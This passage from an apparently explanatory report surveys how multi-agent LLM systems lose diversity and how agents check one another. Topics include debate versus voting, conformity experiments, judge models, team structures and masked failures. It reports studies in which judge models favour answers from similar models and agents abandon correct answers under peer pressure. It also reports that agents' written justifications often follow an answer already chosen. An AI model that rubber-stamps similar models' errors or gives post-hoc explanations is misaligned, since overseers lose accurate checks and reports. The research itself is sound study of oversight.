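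The paper's training method, EDAS, penalises common errors more and rare ones less. Suppose six answers in a group are wrong, and four of them are the same while the other two are each unique. If all six penalties start equal, EDAS raises the penalty on the four by about 10% and lowers it on the other two by about 21%. If all the wrong answers are the same, it raises every penalty by 20%.

Adding EDAS to the standard algorithm, DAPO, raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 54.1%. Liu and colleagues did not test majority votes, but they examined 64 problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. With DAPO alone, the model produced at least one correct answer on 22 of them, and adding EDAS raised that to 30.

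*What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning never expands what a model can solve, based on a fall from 66.7% to 63.3%, or one problem in 30, in the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. The 22 successes are evidence against that claim, although the original model might have solved some of those problems with more attempts.

### Temperature and varied prompts

Engineers who cannot retrain a model can vary its instructions or raise its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of each next word more random. Zhou and Li tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, the player can start with a multiplication (4 × 7 + 5 − 9) or a subtraction ((9 − 5) × 7 − 4). A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones the model never found.

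As reinforcement learning continued, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Most of the loss happened at the first step. The model could still complete many of the missing solutions, but it now almost never started them. Given an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening.

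Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found by only 1.6 percentage points and slightly reduced accuracy. Asking for a different method added 1.4 points, a gain that may be due to chance. Taking half of the attempts from an earlier stage of training added 10 points but cut average accuracy from 27.8% to 16.1%.

Taking more samples from the same model does not solve the lack of diversity either. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol Python tasks with several hundred valid outputs on average, and 512 attempts at each task produced only one to four distinct valid outputs. Mixing answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone.

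Engineers should also measure variety of approach separately from variety of wording, because agents can word their solutions differently while all following the same plan. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that training methods designed to preserve diversity kept no more variety of approach than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### ExComm: redirecting agents while they work

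A system can also compare the agents' plans during the task and redirect agents whose plans overlap. *ExComm* (May 2026), a paper from researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, does this for agents that solve problems with tools such as a code interpreter and web search. Each agent keeps a document of the facts it has established, called its beliefs, and a plan of its remaining steps. After every step, two modules examine the agents' beliefs and plans.

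The consistency module looks for contradictions between agents' beliefs. Suppose one agent has concluded that the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8 is 96, and another that it is 72. The module tests both claims in Python and sends the result only to those two agents. It adds the correction to their beliefs without deleting the original claim, so an agent can reject a bad correction. In one test the module confused two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation, but the agents noticed the mistake and answered correctly.

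The diversification module detects plans that are too similar. If two agents both plan to count down from 100 and test each number, it might send one of them an instruction to list the multiples of 6 and pick out those divisible by 8. An agent receives at most one such instruction per step and must follow it. The agents never see one another's full beliefs or plans, which limits copying.

The consistency module depends on errors causing disagreement between agents. In runs with four independent agents, judge models found that 71.5% of errors on AIME mathematics problems and 67.0% on GAIA, a set of research tasks, were contradicted by at least one other agent. A contradiction counted even when the other claim was also wrong, so these figures measure how many errors could trigger a check, not how many the group could correct. All four agents shared 5.6% of the errors on AIME and 13.6% on GAIA,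 which comparing beliefs cannot expose. In the remaining cases, the other agents had not considered the point.

#### Results and ablations

With four agents based on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and a majority vote, ExComm averaged 46.2% across two years of AIME and three levels of GAIA. Independent agents averaged 39.8%, and the best competing method, a tree search, 40.5%. With Qwen3.5-4B, ExComm reached 62.3%, against 57.3% for the best alternative. The researchers also added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed:

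| System | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 errors corrected | GAIA Level 3 accuracy | GAIA Level 3 errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| With consistency module, replacing beliefs | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| With corrections added as suggestions | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| With diversification module | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

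On AIME, resolving contradictions produced most of the gain, and the diversification module added only 1.1 points, about one more correct answer in 90. On the hardest GAIA tasks, where there are many more ways to search, diversification produced nearly all the improvement.

The paper attributes ExComm's success to agents recovering from more errors, but the ablation only partly supports this. On AIME, the consistency module raised accuracy by six points while the share of errors corrected barely changed. Diversification then raised that share by 17 points with little effect on accuracy. The shares are also uncertain because language models judged which errors the agents had corrected.

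ExComm also did better on average than two methods in which agents share more information. The researchers' version of multi-agent debate, where agents read one another's progress, averaged 41.0% accuracy. Mixture-of-Agents, which merges the agents' work after each step, averaged 42.6%. Merging made the agents' reasoning nearly identical, with a diversity score of 4 out of 100, compared with 53 for debate and 60 for ExComm. The score is based on overlap in wording, so it is only a rough guide to how differently the agents worked. Yet Mixture-of-Agents beat debate overall and beat ExComm on GAIA's middle level, by 34.0% to 30.8%.

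Four ExComm agents slightly outperformed eight independent ones (46.2% to 44.7%) and cost less to run. But they took longer, with a median of 10.5 minutes per problem compared with 7.9.

In one AIME problem, all four agents initially planned to use coordinate geometry. The diversification module switched one of them to a different geometric method, and only that agent solved the problem. A vote selects a lone correct answer like this only if the other three agents all give different answers.

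### Splitting the work on a C compiler

On large projects, agents can duplicate one another's work when the engineer wants them to divide it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, gives an example from Anthropic in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The 100,000-line compiler took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to write, cost just under $20,000, and can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor.

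At first the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to work on. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one to pick another. This stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

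Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler, for comparison. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the agent could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents working on different files now found different bugs. Using GCC this way gave the agents different problems and a way to recognise success, though the agents were no more diverse than before. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required another round of tests.

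Dividing the work this way gives up redundancy. If only one agent fixes a bug, there is no second fix to compare with the first, and the project depends on its tests to catch a bad fix.

The agents' changes also often conflicted when combined. Agents frequently rewrote existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to remove duplicated code. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini added automatic tests to block harmful changes.

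Different solutions are hard to combine even when each is good. Williams and colleagues left programming out of their voting tests because programs have no single final answer to count. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because if one driving policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of the two drives straight into it. A system usually has to choose one plan and discard the rest, after using compute to produce all of them.

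## Having agents check one another's work

A system has to choose among the solutions its agents produce, or decide whether to accept the solution if there is only one. Engineers often give this job to other agents. The value of a check depends mainly on what information the checker has that the agent that produced the solution lacked. The table orders five forms of checking by how much information they add.

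| Form of checking | What the checker has that the author lacked |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The other agents' answers, without their reasons |
| Reviewing finished work | The whole of the work at once, a fresh start and perhaps different training |
| Debating | The other agents' answers and reasons, and a chance to respond to them |
| Auditing reasoning at chosen points | Rival next steps from the same starting point, side by side |
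| External check | A result that no agent's opinion affects, such as a program's output |

Debate ranks above review because debating agents exchange more information, but in experiments it often does no better than a plain vote.

### How many errors a checker removes

Suppose that an author errs on a share e of tasks and a checker examines a random fraction c of the work. The checker cannot see a share s of the errors, perhaps because it has the same misconception or lacks the same document, and it catches a fraction d of the others. If the author fixes every error that the checker catches, the share of tasks that stay wrong is

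e[1 − c(1 − s)d].

With e = 10%, s = 0.3 and d = 0.9, checking everything leaves 3.7% of tasks wrong, and checking half leaves 6.9%. Adding a second checker with the same blind spots to the full check lowers the error rate only to about 3.1%, because errors that neither checker can see make up 3 of the 3.7 percentage points. If the second checker's blind spots were unrelated to the first's, the error rate would fall to 1.4%.

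Checkers also raise false alarms, and authors do not always manage to fix what a checker finds. Let r be the chance that a revision fixes a real error, f the chance that the checker objects to right work, and h the chance that the author then spoils it. The error rate becomes

e[1 − c(1 − s)dr] + (1 − e)cfh.

If the checker examines everything and r = 0.8, f = 0.05 and h = 0.5, the error rate falls only from 10% to 7.2%, and about 42% of the objections are false alarms. For an author that errs on just 2% of tasks, the same checker raises the error rate to 3.4%, and about 80% of its objections are false alarms. A checker that reduced an older model's error rate may therefore raise that of a more accurate successor.

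### Reviewers that resemble the author

A reviewer is likely to be unable to see a larger share of errors when it and the author are similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are more lenient towards models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine models then judged the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

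The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The similarity measure reflects how much more often two models choose the same option, including the same wrong one, than independent models with the same accuracies would.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If the smaller Qwen model was also right on about 41% of the free-form questions, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

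*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same tendency in direct tests where 12 models from four families checked one another's solutions. Reviewers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from having a model from another family check it. These results support arrangements like Copilot's Critique mode, in which Claude reviews GPT's drafts.

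However, a reviewer from another company may become a weaker safeguard over time, because Goel and colleagues found, as in the leaderboard data, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer errors, but other models may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Debate compared with voting

In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' responses and can revise its own, for one or more rounds. The system then takes a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with votes after debate. The table gives average accuracy.

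| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, a central agent merges the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Much of the gap for Qwen comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were almost equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, the vote still scored about 2.5 points higher than debate on those six.

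Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each agent treats its peers' answers as extra evidence. Suppose an agent's belief has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three are right and two are wrong, which brings the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves its chance of being right at 60%. A single debate can raise or lower an agent's chance of being right, but the expected value stays the same, a property that makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

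This conclusion assumes that wrong answers are as persuasive as right ones. To estimate how much debate could help if right answers were more persuasive, the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds of debate then reached 82.9%, well above that of a plain vote. Two methods that don't need the answer key, which steered agents towards the majority's answer, improved on ordinary debate but did not beat the plain vote on average.

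Even if debate leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, it can make their majority vote less accurate by making their errors less independent. If five agents err independently and each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the majority is right 94% of the time. If debate always brought them to the same answer without changing their individual accuracy, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

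#### Consensus and lost independence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this loss of independence. They ran three copies of each of three small open-weight models on 2,400 questions, of which 1,700 had reference answers. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without reading one another's. This separates the effect of discussion from that of extra computation.

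After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to distinguish from chance. But all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

The researchers also ran 12 rounds on 600 of the questions. On those where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents ended up with 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, calculated from right/wrong outcomes, while agents that had reconsidered alone ended up with 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94% and 99% of the debating groups became unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reconsidered alone.

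When three-round debates turned a 2–1 split into a unanimous answer, that answer was the original majority's 73% to 83% of the time. A unanimous verdict after debate may therefore add little to the original 2–1 vote.

An agent's explanation for changing its answer is weak evidence that it had good reasons, because the agent has often settled on the new answer before it writes the explanation. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 22% of those that changed it while reconsidering alone.

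#### Evidence that debate can help

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found better results for individual agents. They ran five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions and studied the 1,040 that had complete data and on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers, so most studies that attribute every change to peers will overstate peers' influence.

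When at least one peer was right, agents that had started with a wrong answer switched to a right one 33% of the time after seeing only their peers' answers. Agents that had started with a right answer switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. Both rates are adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. Seeing the peers' reasoning as well raised the rates to 40% and 32%.

These corrections did not improve the group's decision. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after a full debate and after private reconsideration. Compared with reconsideration, debate corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Among the agents that kept their wrong answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer to learn from.

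### Right answers abandoned under pressure

An agent with the right answer can help a debate only if it keeps that answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading a message that said other models had agreed on a different answer. The researchers wrote these messages, so they could vary the number of peers and whether the peers were right.

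When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched from a right answer to the peers' answer on 22.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rate was 54.8% on graduate-level science questions and 71.0% on short factual questions without answer options. A single wrong peer changed 11.2% of right answers on MMLU. Adding one correct dissenter to the wrong majority lowered the rate on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%.

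Some of these right answers were lucky guesses, which a model may reasonably give up. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separately examined answers that a model had kept when one wrong peer contradicted it. When four wrong peers did so, models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on the science questions.

Agents also give up correct answers in live discussions. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers and debated their verdicts. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that one model, Ministral-3-8B, abandoned right answers 70% of the time on hard arithmetic problems after reading its peers' work.

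#### Stubborn agents also reject good corrections

Engineers can tell agents to keep their answers when peers disagree, but the agents then correct fewer of their own mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. They tested five prompts designed to reduce conformity. Every prompt that clearly improved resistance reduced receptivity. The strongest of the published methods raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3.

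The right balance depends on how reliable the peers are. Without any special prompt, the models' average resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and their receptivity 59.6%. Suppose an agent disagrees with four unanimous peers and one side is right. At these rates, letting the agent revise its answer improves its accuracy if the peers are right more than about 30% of the time. Conformity was harmful in these experiments because the researchers made the peers wrong. Following peers that are usually right is sensible, provided they did not all copy the same answer.

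Agents also respond to who their peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all agreed on a wrong option. Without group labels, the models adopted that option 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had an effect, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong "Group Green" majority only 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect. Engineers can leave out the author's identity unless an agent needs to know who wrote a message.

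### How team structure affects errors

Agents that divide a long task read one another's work, so the team's structure affects whether an error spreads. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They tested nine models in 260 configurations and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent.

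In the independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs. Agents in decentralised teams debated with one another, while those in centralised teams worked under a coordinating agent that checked their results. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct communication between agents.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Reasoning turns | Reported error amplification |
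|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification factors in the last column estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average completion rates in the table imply even smaller differences. The amplification factor also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

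The independent teams, which did not vote, did worst. This shows that running several agents gives little protection if nothing compares their results, but it is not evidence against voting. The teams with a coordinator or a debate completed about as many tasks as one agent but took about four to six times as many turns.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. A coordinator raised the completion rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of a question in parallel. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. These results do not separate the effect of checking from that of dividing the work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the false-alarm formula, although Kim and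 colleagues attribute it to coordination overhead.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that spreads through a team. Let β be the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another that reads its work, and δ the rate at which agents recover from it. An error initially spreads if βλ > δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. In a team of five where each agent reads the work of the other four, λ is 4, so δ has to be more than four times β to stop the spread.

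In that paper, errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones, but Kim and colleagues reported that errors were amplified least in teams with a central coordinator. Both results could hold if the effect depends on whether the coordinator checks incoming work, because a coordinator that does can stop an error, while one that doesn't passes the error to the whole team.

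### Auditing the steps where agents diverge

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out that in ordinary debate, every agent receives the same pool of answers, but none has to inspect a particular response, locate its mistake and explain how it affects the conclusion. An audit assigns that task to one agent and limits it to the steps that matter.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that works as follows:

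1. It splits each agent's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that have the same meaning, which produces a tree. Agents that reason alike share a branch until they diverge.
3. At each fork, it shows an auditing model the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The auditor picks the branch with the best support, and the process continues from there to a final answer.

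In one example, the agents agreed on a plan for a problem about ordering pizza but carried it out differently. One branch mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person who was not in the problem. The auditor rejected both and chose an answer that only a minority had given.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor to ignore how many agents supported each branch. They trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

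With small Llama and Qwen models, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged across four team designs and four benchmarks. The researchers also separated cases in which the majority was right from cases in which only a minority was right. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

| Method | Right majorities kept | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
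| A judge that reads the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

An audit improves on voting only if correctable wrong majorities are common enough relative to right ones. At these rates, AgentAuditor beats voting if there is at least one correctable wrong majority for every 24 right ones. The judge that read the full solutions would beat voting only if correctable wrong majorities were about one and a half times as common as right ones, which would be unusual. AgentAuditor also used 45% fewer tokens than that judge because it did not have to read everything.

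On problems from the AMC mathematics competition, AgentAuditor corrected 82% of the wrong majorities and kept 92% of the right ones. These percentages are very uncertain because they could come from as few as 11 wrong majorities and 12 right ones. The benefit shrank with stronger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the gain over voting was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

An audit, like a vote, cannot lower the all-wrong rate. If every agent makes the same mistake at the same step, there is no fork for the auditor to examine.

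### Where mutual checking works

The best argument for mutual checking is that recognising an error can be much easier than avoiding one. Finding the factors of 3,599 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that they are 59 and 61. A second agent can also catch a slip that it would not have made itself. The results of Hao and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues show that agents can recognise a right answer that others have missed.

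The main objection to mutual checking is that agents can agree on an answer without verifying it. If two agents both remember the wrong date for a battle, discussing it adds no information about the date. More opinions may add little, as with the panel of nine judges that was worth about two independent votes, and debate makes the opinions even less independent.

Hussain and Nielbo's experiment helps show where each side is right. They also tested prompting models to work through the question step by step before answering, with their peers' answers in view. They divided MMLU into 20 subjects in which a model can often work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall.

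| Subjects | Resistance without reasoning | With reasoning | Receptivity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer can be worked out | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Answer depends on recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On subjects where the models could work out the answer, reasoning made them better both at keeping right answers and at accepting good corrections. It made no clear difference on the recall subjects. It also did not improve both abilities on the graduate-level science questions, which the models could rarely solve, because a wrong derivation doesn't help a model judge a peer's answer. Mutual checking is therefore most promising for calculations, code and plans with explicit constraints, provided the checker could do the work itself. Agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer when agents can only recall the facts or when the request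 is ambiguous.

The way agents exchange their work matters even on suitable tasks. In Choi and colleagues' debates, for example, arithmetic accuracy fell steeply. An engineer can reduce this risk by having each agent derive and record its own answer before it sees any others. The first answers then remain available for a vote, and disagreements among them show where an audit is worthwhile.

### What an external check adds

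An external check provides evidence that none of the agents had, and agents cannot change its result by arguing, however many there are. Hussain and Nielbo suggest, but have not tested, that looking up a source or running a tool should improve both resistance and receptivity on questions where reasoning does not.

In the earlier example, a review left 3.7% of tasks wrong, and a second reviewer with the same blind spots lowered this to 3.1%. If the engineer instead adds a test that catches 80% of all errors, whether or not the reviewers can see them, the error rate falls to 0.74%. The second reviewer catches more of the errors that reviewers can see, but the test also catches most of those they cannot.

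Proof checkers give mathematics a particularly strong external check. A checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however many agents find it convincing. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to rely on agreement among the agents.

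Most tasks have no check this complete. A test suite checks only the cases it contains, which is how the smallest-circle mistake got past the acceptance tests in the coding-agent experiment. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, a misreading of the request is likely to appear in both, and the code will pass the tests.

A proof checker has a similar limit, since it confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the theorem is the one the user wanted. The Navier–Stokes proof allows an outside force on the fluid, so it does not settle what happens without one. A person or agent still has to compare the formal statement or the test with the original request, and can misread the request in the same way the author did.

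## Finding errors that are averaged, hidden or delayed

A check can only catch an error that reaches it in a recognisable form. When several agents work together, an error may be obscured by averaging, masked by other agents' correct answers, or have no visible effect until much later. The output can look normal in all of these cases, so an engineer also needs to monitor each agent.

### Averaging numerical outputs

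Agents that estimate a quantity, such as a delivery time, often combine their outputs by averaging them. Ueda and Nakano showed in 1996 how the squared error of such an average splits into three parts. For M agents, in the form that *DICE* (2021) gives, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

Bias is how far, and in which direction, the agents' outputs differ from the truth on average. Variance measures how much one agent's output scatters around its own average, and covariance measures how much two agents' outputs vary together.

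Suppose that ten agents each have a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, and that the correlation between any two agents' outputs is 0.5. The variance is then 36 and the covariance 18. One agent alone has an expected squared error of 4 + 36 = 40, and the average of all ten has

4 + 36/10 + 0.9 × 18 = 23.8.

If the agents were independent, the figure would be 7.6. With the correlation at 0.5, it would stay at 22 or above however many agents were added. The bias contributes 4 in every case, because averaging removes only scatter that the agents don't share.

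Biases can cancel if they are in opposite directions. If five of the ten agents tend to estimate 2 too high and the other five 2 too low, the bias term becomes zero and the error falls to 19.8. Copies of one model usually have biases in the same direction, so mixing models is more likely to cancel them than adding copies.

This arithmetic applies to plain averages and squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that covariance explains the benefit of diversity in this way only when the combining rule is a simple average, and *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) mentions only an approximate version for classification. An engineer therefore cannot use the formula to predict how well a majority vote will do.

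#### Averages that no agent would choose

Averaging can also reduce squared error while making the output useless. Suppose a customer asks for "10 boxes", and half of the purchasing agents order 10 items while the other half order ten boxes of 24, or 240 items. The average order is 125 items. If the customer wanted 240, the expected squared error is 26,450 for a randomly chosen agent and 13,225 for the average. Averaging halves the squared error but reduces the chance of a correct order from 50% to zero.

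Voting on each part of a decision separately can cause the same problem. In railway signalling, for example, a program may stop either of two trains to let the other pass. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) uses this example and warns that a vote on individual values may not produce a consistent set. If three trains approach a section of track that has room for two, three programs might each make a safe choice, each stopping a different train. Every train then has two votes to proceed, so all three enter.

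The remedy is to vote on whole plans, at points where all the programs must agree on a plan before continuing. Bishop notes that these points constrain the programs' designs and may make them less diverse.

One wild value can shift an average, and a median protects against this. If three agents report 10, 11 and 1,000, the average is about 340 and the median is 11. The median is a much better output, but an engineer who sees only the 11 has no sign that an agent has failed.

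### Failing members behind a healthy vote

A majority vote hides failures in the same way. Suppose some of the five independent agents from the earlier example, each wrong on 10% of two-way tasks, start to fail on every task.

| Members that always fail | Tasks the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 100% |

With one failed member, the ensemble is still right on about 95% of tasks, which is better than a single working agent, so a user would probably not notice the failure. But the ensemble has lost most of its protection, and two more failures would make it useless.

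The Saturn V rocket's guidance computer ran three copies of each logic module and took a majority vote. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy*, a failure that the vote masked before launch would have left the computer less reliable than one without redundancy, because both remaining copies would then have to work. If each working copy has a 95% chance of surviving the flight, a module with three working copies at launch has a 99.3% chance of working throughout, but one with a copy that has already failed has only a 90% chance. A single copy without voting has a 95% chance. The designers therefore included disagreement detectors, which signalled to equipment on the ground whenever the inputs to a vote differed.

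#### A sensor failure that lasted four years

In 2005 a masked failure nearly caused an accident on a Boeing 777. A unit with six accelerometers supplied motion data to the aircraft's flight controls. According to the official investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset event* (2007), one accelerometer failed in June 2001 and began giving high readings, so the unit stopped using it. A processor in the unit failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Neither failure triggered a new warning, because both came under the same general maintenance message as the 2001 failure.

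On 1 August 2005, a second accelerometer failed as the aircraft climbed out of Perth. Because of a software fault, the unit began using the accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The aircraft pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and later landed safely.

In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway describe how redundancy hid the problem from the people who could have dealt with it. The maintenance message did not appear in the cockpit, and the manufacturer let airlines decide on economic grounds when to replace the unit. Other aircraft had a checklist for unreliable airspeed readings, but this crew had none because the designers expected the redundant systems to prevent such readings.

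Redundancy also reduced the first pitching movement, because the flight computer compared the unit's data with a backup's and took the middle value. The designers had considered this step unnecessary. The incident required both a masked failure and an undiscovered software fault. Four other units of the same type had each had two accelerometers fail, with no reports of false data. The longer the failed part stayed in place, the more time there was for the software fault to combine with it.

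### Logic that hides several errors and reveals them together

Errors can also stay hidden within a single program or agent. Bishop describes this in an experiment with separately written programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One output was a single bit that was on if any of several conditions held. If a program calculated one condition wrongly, the mistake could change the output only when all the other conditions were false.

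Bishop calls this a "shutter effect". The same input opens the shutter in every version at once, so their failures coincide even if their internal errors are independent. Suppose two programs each miscalculate a condition on 10% of inputs, independently, and the other conditions are all false on 5% of inputs. Each program then fails visibly on 0.5% of inputs. Independence would predict that they fail together on 0.0025%, but the actual figure is

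0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05%,

which is 20 times as high. In general the ratio is about one over the probability that the shutter is open, whatever the internal error rates are.

The missile-defence task that Knight and Leveson used contains many such conditions. Bishop calculates that masking could make joint failures on this task 10 or 100 times as common as they would be if failures were independent, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. Part of the tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's experiment may therefore come from the task's logic and not from programmers thinking alike.

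Any step that reduces many inputs to fewer outputs can hide errors. For example, a panel of reviewing agents might reject a change to a program if it fails any of ten criteria. A reviewer that cannot recognise security flaws will still reject most insecure changes if they also have untidy code or missing tests. The weakness affects its verdict only when an insecure change passes the other nine criteria. If all the reviewers share this weakness, the panel could perform well on ordinary bad changes but approve an insecure change that has no other faults.

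### How agent teams absorb errors

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured how often language-model teams make errors that the final result does not reveal. They collected 1,828 traces (complete records of a team's work) from nine combinations of team and benchmark. The tasks included web research, mathematics and software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the "implicit failures" in each trace, meaning local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and labelled what happened to each one.

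Two people audited 45 of the traces to check the labels. Both kept 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed, and they never both rejected the same error. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, although they agreed on only five of these. The marked errors are therefore mostly real, but the counts are probably too low.

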